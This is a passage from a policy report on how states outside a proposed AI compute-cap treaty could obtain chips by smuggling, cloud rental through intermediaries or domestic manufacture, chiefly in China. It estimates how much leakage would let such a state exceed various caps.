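China has a huge market, dozens of established dealers, and companies with branches all over Southeast Asia. Few other countries could build a comparable trade quickly, but a small outsider might not need to. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one in a thousand leaked to a single outsider, that country would have 22,000, more than twice the number needed to reach the MIRI draft's cap in little more than a day.

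Better monitoring would help members discover that those chips had gone, but a non-signatory state would have no duty to return them or let inspectors in. Chips that stopped working without a regularly renewed certificate, as Belfield suggests, would be worth much less to a smuggler. Engineers would have to make the certificate check very hard to remove, because a non-signatory state could spend years trying to disable it.

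## Renting denied chips through the cloud

A developer in a non-signatory state can use denied chips without smuggling them across a border. It can rent them from a data centre in another country, upload its training data and code, and download the finished model as a file. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so they would pass a location check.

A company in an embargoed country can also set up a subsidiary elsewhere. The subsidiary buys chips as a local business, then uses them for its parent or leases them to others. An outsider could do this inside member states, so a cap treaty needs rules about who uses chips as well as where they go.

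### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over smuggling, also rents out chips. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. The investigation concerns missing chips, but the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found could serve Chinese customers without leaving the region.

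Nobody seems to have published a good count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's total for China includes chips rented from Western cloud providers, and it is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents higher than the total implied by Epoch AI's figures, which exclude those chips. The difference is only a loose guide to the rented amount, because the two totals also differ on smuggling.

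The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in reaction to new American restrictions in November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of that business were H100 rentals at $2 an hour per chip, it would have paid for about 140,000 chips for five years.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, writes that RiCloud AI is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, which gives it priority access to the newest chips. RiCloud AI's parent is Yuxing InfoTech, but Nvidia's filings count RiCloud AI's purchases as domestic sales.

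The other company, Aivres, makes servers. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server company Inspur in 2023, Inspur renamed its American subsidiary Aivres and kept buying Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). Asia Times cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 chips.

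Some of the chips that the Chinese-owned companies bought went to firms in Southeast Asia, by lease or by sale. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) points out. It is quite possible that neither broke the law. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could get the use of a banned chip in three steps, none of which necessarily needed a licence:

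1. Nvidia sells the chip to a Chinese-owned company in California. The chip stays in the United States, so this is not an export.
2. That company ships it to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, whose owner is not Chinese.
3. The data centre rents the chip to a developer in China, and American export law did not treat renting as an export.

*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 American officials feared Chinese companies had used overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips. The export-control bureau responded with guidance. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. This requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and remained in force after that rule was abandoned,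 but it did not cover sales inside the United States.

### What American export law covers

The gap over renting goes back to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. The bureau repeated this advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. After the controls on AI chips began in October 2022, the advice meant that a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips it was forbidden to buy.

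In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the proposal when Biden left office a year later, and Trump then revoked the executive order that had called for the reports.

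Providers still seem to have no general duty of this kind. In June 2026, two congressmen introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Narrower duties exist under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, printed in the Federal Register (2026), which requires the buyer to screen remote users and the applicant to list any in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

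The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover cloud computing. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025. It had passed the House by February 2026 but had gone no further by mid-November.

The Trump administration acted without waiting for the Senate. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February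 2027 or face future export restrictions. The new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries also covers the second of the three steps above, unless the chips are for an American company.

The rule probably has less effect on data centres inside the United States, because it applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad. Tang and Tran report that specialists thought limits on overseas data centres were "quite doable", since the seller can attach conditions to the export. The specialists thought it would be legally harder to restrict the use of chips on American soil, so the Remote Access Security Act would still be useful.

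### Where the American threshold falls

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100-equivalents going by the H200's score. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 760 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would need more than 40 years to reach 10²⁷. The American threshold would be too high to enforce the lower cap but reasonably safe for the higher one, provided that a customer could not rent just under the limit in many places.

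The bureau anticipated some of this. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as one. It is less clear whether the limit applies when ten unrelated companies each rent 700 chips to the same customer and only the customer's software connects the chips.

The exemption for recommender systems is another weak point. It lets online shops and social media companies rent any amount of computing power to choose what their users see, but much of the same hardware can train a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, and a customer training a language model has a strong incentive to describe the work as recommendations.

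Countries that tolerate evasion also face penalties. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements. Treaty members could adopt similar penalties, though a country that hosts large data centres might itself be a member.

### Two designs for a treaty

Under the MIRI draft, non-members could rent members' chips because inspectors would monitor those chips for forbidden training regardless of the customer. Members could choose a stricter version that bans non-members from both renting the chips and accessing members' models.

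| | Supervised rental | Ban on rental and model access |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must know about customers | Which accounts belong together | Who ultimately owns or controls each one |
| What it must know about their work | Whether they are training a model, and with how many operations | Very little |
| Who checks | Inspectors in the data centre | The provider's own staff, under government supervision |
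| The easiest way round it | Splitting a training run into pieces | Renting through a front company in a member state |

For supervised rental, Scher and colleagues would start by checking whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections and allow more uses.

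Training can be hard to tell apart from use. Developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Producing those answers looks much like serving customers, so an inspector also has to check whether the results are used to train the model.

A ban avoids that problem, but it depends on knowing who the customer is, which can be difficult. In the case of RiCloud AI, even a preferred partner of Nvidia appeared in its accounts as an ordinary American buyer. Tang and Tran also cite reports of Chinese users who rented through intermediaries in permissive countries to hide their identity.

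Banning outsiders from using models would be even harder to enforce. Members might want such a ban because an outsider can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. But providers would have to identify everyone who uses their chatbots, and anyone in a member state could still pass the answers to outsiders.

### How to split a large job

A developer could split a forbidden training run across cloud providers, training at one until it neared the reporting threshold, then downloading the partly trained model and continuing at the next. Ten providers could each perform about 10²³ operations, and none would see a run that reached the MIRI draft's cap. This requires no special technique beyond copying a file, which might be 100 to 200 gigabytes for a model of 10 billion parameters.

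The state could also run the pieces of its training run on several rented clusters at the same time. Each cluster keeps a copy of the model, trains it on different data, and sends its changes to the others. For the same model, one set of changes is about 20 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes three seconds and the clusters exchange changes after every step, they spend most of their time waiting. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead adds only about 1% to the training time, though the model may learn somewhat less from the same number of operations.

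Governments could counter this kind of splitting by lowering the threshold. Several specialists told Tang and Tran that if a developer could split a job among about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the compute used in the run that governments wanted to stop. The MIRI draft's approval threshold is lower still, at a hundredth of its cap. To exceed the cap while keeping each account below that threshold, a developer would need more than a hundred accounts, each renting roughly 16 H100s for a week.

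More than a hundred such accounts would probably leave traces. Tang and Tran mention the timing of access, how software coordinates the work, and shared payment or identity details. But searching for these patterns means monitoring many innocent customers. Some of the specialists expected little intrusion, because ordinary work uses far less computing power than frontier training. That is true if the threshold is high, but at $2 an hour for an H100, 10²² FLOP costs less than $6,000, which plenty of university groups and small companies can afford.

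Under a treaty, inspectors in every large data centre could report to the treaty's technical body, which could add up the computing power each developer rents from different cloud providers. Nobody does this today, because each provider sees only its own customers. The inspectors would also have to record how much training a model had already received before a customer uploaded it. Otherwise a developer could still evade the cap by moving a model from one provider to the next during training.

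### Whether supervised rental is a leak

Members keep far more control over a chip they rent out than over one they sell. Cloud providers already measure usage for billing, so they can see how much a customer computes, and they can cut the customer off midway through a run.

Rental could also reduce smuggling. Tang and Tran expect that if governments restrict cloud access, some customers will buy hardware instead, including through grey markets. A hospital network or bank that can rent all the computing power it needs has little reason to pay a smuggler double the normal price. Its government also has a weaker case for subsidising a domestic chip industry.

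Letting non-members rent chips through the cloud also weakens their incentive to join. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but this offer is less appealing if outsiders can rent it too. Members could give one another priority or lower prices, but an outsider that wanted only ordinary services might be content to pay a little more.

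A more serious objection is that, even if monitoring works perfectly, an outsider can put its permitted work on rented chips and use its own, which nobody inspects, for the forbidden run. If it owned 100,000 H100s, a run exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy all of them for about four months. Rental would let the government move the services that normally use those chips to members' data centres instead of shutting them down, so hardly anyone at home would notice. Rental makes little difference with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the same chips would finish the run in under three hours.

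According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may respond to the November 2026 rule by training at home and running their finished models in data centres overseas. That would free their chips in China for training, even though they would do no training abroad.

A sudden rise in rentals might at least warn members that something was happening, though an outsider would also rent more if its old chips were failing. For stronger assurance, members could copy the full-scope safeguards of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and rent only to countries that let inspectors see all the chips they use, including their own. A country that accepted this would already be meeting many of the requirements of membership. A small importer with few chips of its own could easily meet the condition, and members could probably waive it. The condition would be essential for China, which would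 be very unlikely to agree.

Outsiders may not want to depend on rented chips. Tang and Tran note that owning hardware can be cheaper and leaves a company less exposed to policy changes. The November 2026 rule, for example, gave data centres 90 days to get a licence for customers they had been serving legally. Any government deciding whether to run its hospitals on members' chips would want a much longer guarantee. Members could offer one for permitted services while keeping the right to stop a training run at once.

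## Whether an outsider can make its own AI chips

An outsider that cannot buy, smuggle or rent enough chips might try to make them. China already does, so it is the best evidence of how far a determined state can get without other countries' best tools. China faces looser restrictions than a treaty embargo would impose, because its companies can still legally buy many of the tools and parts they need.

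### Where members could interrupt production

Engineers first design a chip with specialised software. A factory then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch material away or deposit more of it. The factory then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Finally, packaging joins the processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

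| Step | What members could refuse | China's position | Most other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design software | Good designers, some dependence on foreign software | Few experienced designers |
| Lithography | Machines, lenses, servicing | A few home-made DUV machines, an EUV prototype | Stopped |
| Etching and deposition | Machines, spare parts | Strong, especially for older chips | Stopped |
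| Memory | HBM, and tools for stacking it | Early production, well short of demand | Stopped |
| Packaging | Bonding machines | Strong | Some have packaging plants, but not for AI chips |

Chinese chip executives said the United States has tried to hold China back in design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, especially EUV machines, according to TrendForce. However, Chinese toolmakers have strong products for steps including etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing, mainly for chips at 28 nanometres and above, according to Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*. One of them, AMEC, says factories can also use its tools for 5-nanometre chips.

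Members have the most unused leverage over packaging. Epoch AI reports that most of the machines for bonding dies on top of one another fall outside current export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A treaty could stop such sales, though by then Chinese factories might already own enough machines.

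Refusing parts and servicing would also affect machines an outsider already owns. Even China's new home-made DUV machines contain some critical Japanese parts, according to Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. But the supplier states have never cut China off completely, so it is hard to say how quickly its factories would slow down.

### Printing fine circuits with older machines

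SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it has to print its most advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and the longer wavelength makes fine lines harder to print.

Factories can print lines closer together than a machine's limit by exposing the same layer several times. Suppose a machine can't print lines less than 80 nanometres apart. The factory can print one set of lines at that spacing, then shift the pattern by 40 nanometres and print a second set in the gaps. With four exposures, the lines would be 20 nanometres apart.

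Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before. If a chip had ten very fine layers and each exposure succeeded 99% of the time, about 90% of chips would survive one exposure per layer, but only about 67% would survive four per layer. Those layers would also take about four times as much machine time.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that some Chinese factories may still buy, can print 7-nanometre chips. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

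Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, a process that gets 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone chip, would get only 12% at 800 square millimetres. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 model has two of about 400. On the same assumptions, the smaller dies would raise the share of good ones from 18% to 35%. Real yields may be higher, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

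### How much China produces

Most estimates of Chinese output are for Huawei's AI chips, which are sold under the name Ascend. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly the 910B model, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, mostly the faster 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire used a middle scenario and a deliberately generous one. Epoch AI based its estimate of 2026 output on the amount of memory available to Huawei.

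The table converts these counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, as half an H100, and its total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the 910B's computing performance at about a third of the H100's.

| Year | Estimate by | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
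| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 170,000–290,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | About 570,000 |
| 2025 | McGuire | 400,000–800,000 | 320,000–640,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| 2026 | McGuire | 1–2 million | 650,000–1.3 million |

Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

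The estimates for 2025 differ widely, partly because it is uncertain how many dies Huawei could pair with memory. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips, a quarter of what Patel and colleagues expected.

Estimates of Huawei's output also depend on how its chips are converted to H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 using 4-bit numbers is about as fast as an H100 using 8-bit numbers, which may be why Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version between the H100 and the H200. Counted that way, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but low-precision arithmetic is harder to use for training. By contrast, McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C only 60% as good as an H100 in practice.

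Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, equal to 880,000 H100s, would be less than 4% of that. Even in McGuire's scenario, which is generous to Huawei, its output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Yet on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 880,000 H100s could exceed even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

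### The foreign parts inside Huawei's chips

Much of this output used dies made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo, in 2024. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so 2.9 million dies would have been enough for every Ascend chip that Patel and colleagues counted in 2024 and 2025, even if some were lost in packaging.

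SMIC was also making dies for Huawei in those years, but McGuire suspects that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in the 910B and 910C, or even all. One reason is that the Ascend 950, which depends more on SMIC, is slower on paper than the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working chips from each wafer. Either way, making the chips in China has somewhat reduced their performance.

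Huawei's memory came from abroad too. Chinese companies obtained about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement.

Chinese companies stockpiled tools in the same way. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it. Japan and the Netherlands often copy American restrictions six months late or not at all, and Chinese buyers place rush orders in the meantime. Treaty members would do better to stop sales the day they announce an embargo, or preferably before negotiations make one look likely.

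### The shortage of memory

A processor is useful only if data reaches it quickly enough. HBM delivers data quickly by stacking memory dies and connecting them to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SMIC would soon have plenty of capacity for processor dies, and that the supply of HBM would instead limit how many AI chips Huawei could make. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and thought Huawei would make fewer than a million AI chips that year.

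Huawei has partly worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, half of the 1.5 million Huawei chips expected in 2026 use slower, more ordinary memory. Huawei designed this version for processing a user's prompt, which requires less memory speed than generating the answer. The other half depends largely on foreign HBM.

| Source of memory, 2026 | Ascend chips |
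|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The forecast assumes that CXMT increases its monthly HBM production from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

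Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case in which China's memory industry keeps growing just as fast. Huawei's output then reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This is still far below what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but up to twenty times Huawei's 2026 output. The sceptics of denial predict this pattern of slow growth, then a rapid rise. The rise would probably require CXMT to keep buying foreign tools or replace them with Chinese ones, so a strict treaty embargo might prevent it.

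### China's own lithography machines

A Shanghai company, Aishengna, has delivered five of China's first home-made immersion DUV machines to factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). These machines print finer lines by shining light through a thin layer of water. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. China hopes to make about 20 in 2027.

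China's lithography machines are outdated as well as scarce. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*, the best one, developed by Yuliangsheng, is comparable to a machine ASML designed in 2008. The Chinese machine's lenses reportedly come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that Huawei is financing the companies involved and persuading factories to try their machines. An analyst described Huawei's role as "a central orchestrating power".

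China has also built an EUV prototype. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers completed it in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, using parts from old ASML machines and from second-hand markets. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

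In October 2026, Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese parts and was three to five years from mass production. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies low power and uncertain long-term stability as the main problems. The source produces 15 watts, compared with roughly 250 watts or more in ASML's production machines, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer.

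Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade other countries to lift their restrictions. He points out that China announced an advanced DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

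ASML's history provides a rough check on these dates. ASML finished its first EUV prototype in 2001, and customers sold the first commercial chips made with its machines 18 years later, in 2019. At that pace, China would reach the same stage in 2043. It should be faster, because it can study machines that already work and has hired people who built them. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* makes a similar comparison, matching the present Chinese machine to an old ASML model and counting how long ASML took to get from that model to a more advanced one. This method works less well if members also cut off the second-hand parts and foreign lenses that China has relied on, since ASML could always buy from the best suppliers.

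### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei reported in 2025 that it had used 8,192 of its Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter language model, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's cap. In January 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

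DeepSeek had a worse experience. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Huawei's engineers presumably know best how to work around its faults. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, but as they use Ascends more, they will help Huawei find and fix those faults.

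Pangu Ultra shows that chips designed in China can train a large model. It doesn't show that China could have trained one under a complete embargo, because many of Huawei's Ascend chips from that period contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### How much the controls changed

Beijing began funding its chip industry on a large scale in 2014, eight years before the controls of October 2022. Reuters traces the EUV project to a six-year programme and says that China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses of at least $420,000. However, the United States had been pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales since 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so the project may be partly a response to earlier American restrictions.

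Patel and colleagues report that Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The timing suggests that the controls spurred this spending. But much of the money went to foreign suppliers, so the total is a poor measure of how well China can make its own tools.

The controls also appear to have held China back. Three people told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM for all the dies Chinese factories could make, Huawei could have produced over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. On these figures, the memory shortage cut Huawei's output by nearly four-fifths.

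This calculation compares the present controls with a world in which Huawei can buy memory but its customers still can't buy Nvidia's best chips. If those customers could buy them, many would, and Huawei might not find buyers for 5 million Ascends. Bans on finished chips probably increase demand for Chinese ones, while bans on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many China can make. Since 2022 the limits on supply seem to have mattered more to Huawei's output, which has lagged behind Chinese demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up.

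Epoch AI found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times as fast as Huawei's 910C by 2025. The gap narrowed partly because Huawei had access to TSMC's factories. Now that Huawei depends more on SMIC, Epoch AI puts the gap at about seven times and expects it to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The later figures use 4-bit arithmetic, which favours Nvidia's newest chips, so some of the apparent widening comes from the change in measurement.

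Controls on chipmaking tools and memory therefore look more useful to a treaty than bans on chips alone, although the effect is hard to measure because Chinese subsidies grew over the same years.

### Starting without a chip industry

A country that imports all its AI chips would need much longer than China to make its own. Techzine's *Calls for a Chinese ASML are growing louder* cites Chinese executives who describe ASML as mainly an assembler of other firms' work, with about 5,000 suppliers and 100,000 components in a single machine. China already had chip factories and toolmakers when it started its national chip fund in 2014, and it still took twelve years to deliver its first few immersion DUV machines.

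A large, rich country could work on lithography, memory and packaging at the same time. Even then, 15 to 20 years seems optimistic for building a complete supply chain for modern AI chips, and most countries would probably never finish one. Once a factory was built, its first chips would still take months. JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer and two more to package the chips, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

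Countries that already host foreign-owned chip factories, such as Israel and Singapore, have a head start. If either stayed outside a treaty, its government could seize a factory and have most of the machines it needed. Members would then stop sending spare parts, chemicals and engineers, and the factory might not run well for long.

A seized 28-nanometre factory might not have to run for long if the cap were very low. Suppose it made a simple AI chip with a hundredth of an H100's speed. The country would need 10,000 of them to match the 100 H100s that could reach the MIRI draft's cap in about four months. If each wafer yielded 50 working chips, 200 wafers would be enough, which is a tiny order for a commercial factory. Engineers would still have to design the chip, find memory for it and get 10,000 slow chips to work together, which could take years. This possibility helps explain why Scher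 and colleagues would control chips and tools down to the 28-nanometre generation. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the country would need 10 million such chips to reach the cap in the same time, and a crude design would be much less practical.

### China as a supplier to other outsiders

Most importers would find it far easier to buy Chinese chips than to make their own, and if China stayed outside the treaty, members could do little to stop the sales.

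Such sales are unlikely to be large yet. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates had half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei had made in China that year. He found no evidence of a Chinese company operating a large cluster of AI chips abroad, and argued that China could not equip big data centres both at home and overseas.

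Huawei would like a wider market eventually. It wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). That would make it easier for foreign customers to switch from Nvidia. Beijing might also accept a chip shortage at home to win an ally or weaken an embargo it opposed.

A small outsider would not need many of China's chips. One per cent of Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 8,800 H100-equivalents. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day but would take more than three and a half years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. If Huawei's output grew as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, 1% of a year's production in 2030 could reach the higher cap in two to three months.

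China might still refuse to sell chips. Even if it wanted to build powerful AI itself, it might not want its neighbours to have it, and treaty members could offer it something in return for restraint even if it would not sign. But that restraint would then depend on a separate bargain, which Beijing could abandon. China kept supplying reactors to Pakistan after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

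## How much computing power an outsider would need

The largest training run an outsider can complete depends on how many chips it has and how long it is willing to wait, whether it smuggles the chips, rents them or makes them. Comparing that run with a proposed cap shows how much leakage would let an outsider exceed the cap.

### From chips to operations

Nvidia rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume a training run gets half the rated speed, or about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. A thousand H100s would then perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days. A hundred thousand H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

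| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Similar amount of leakage to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 12 days | 32 years | The Hao Global case (1,776 H100s) |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 28 hours | 3 years | Low estimate for 2024 (13,000) |
| 100,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 3 hours | 4 months | Central estimate for 2024 (103,000) |
| 660,000 | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 25 minutes | 18 days | Median estimate of the total through 2025 |

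The estimates for 2024 come from CNAS, and the total through 2025 comes from Epoch AI. The smuggled chips probably belong to many buyers, so no Chinese developer could use all 660,000 at once. A government that wanted one very large training run could buy or seize the chips, but it would still have to connect them.

Real training can also be slower than in the table. According to Belfield, Llama 3 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip, that would take 29 days. With 16-bit numbers, which halve the rated speed, and chips that achieve only 40% of that speed, it would take 73 days. Even if every run took two and a half times as long as in the table, 10,000 chips would need only three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

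### Low caps and small leaks

Published proposals set very different caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, above 10²⁵ in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and above 10²⁷ in two others, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

An outsider with too few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that at today's rate of improvement, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting. Under a treaty like MIRI's, which would slow improvement, the limit would be about two years.

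| Cap | H100s that reach it in 100 days | H100s that reach it in two years | Share of 660,000 smuggled chips needed for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 120 | 16 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,200 | 160 | 1 in 550 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,000 | 1,600 | 1 in 55 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 120,000 | 16,000 | 1 in 5.5 |

Suppose smugglers tried to bring 660,000 H100-equivalents to a single outsider and members stopped 90% of them. The outsider would get 66,000, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in almost six months and 10²⁴ in about four hours. To keep it from reaching the lower cap within 100 days, members would have to stop about 99.98% of the chips, which no customs service is likely to do.

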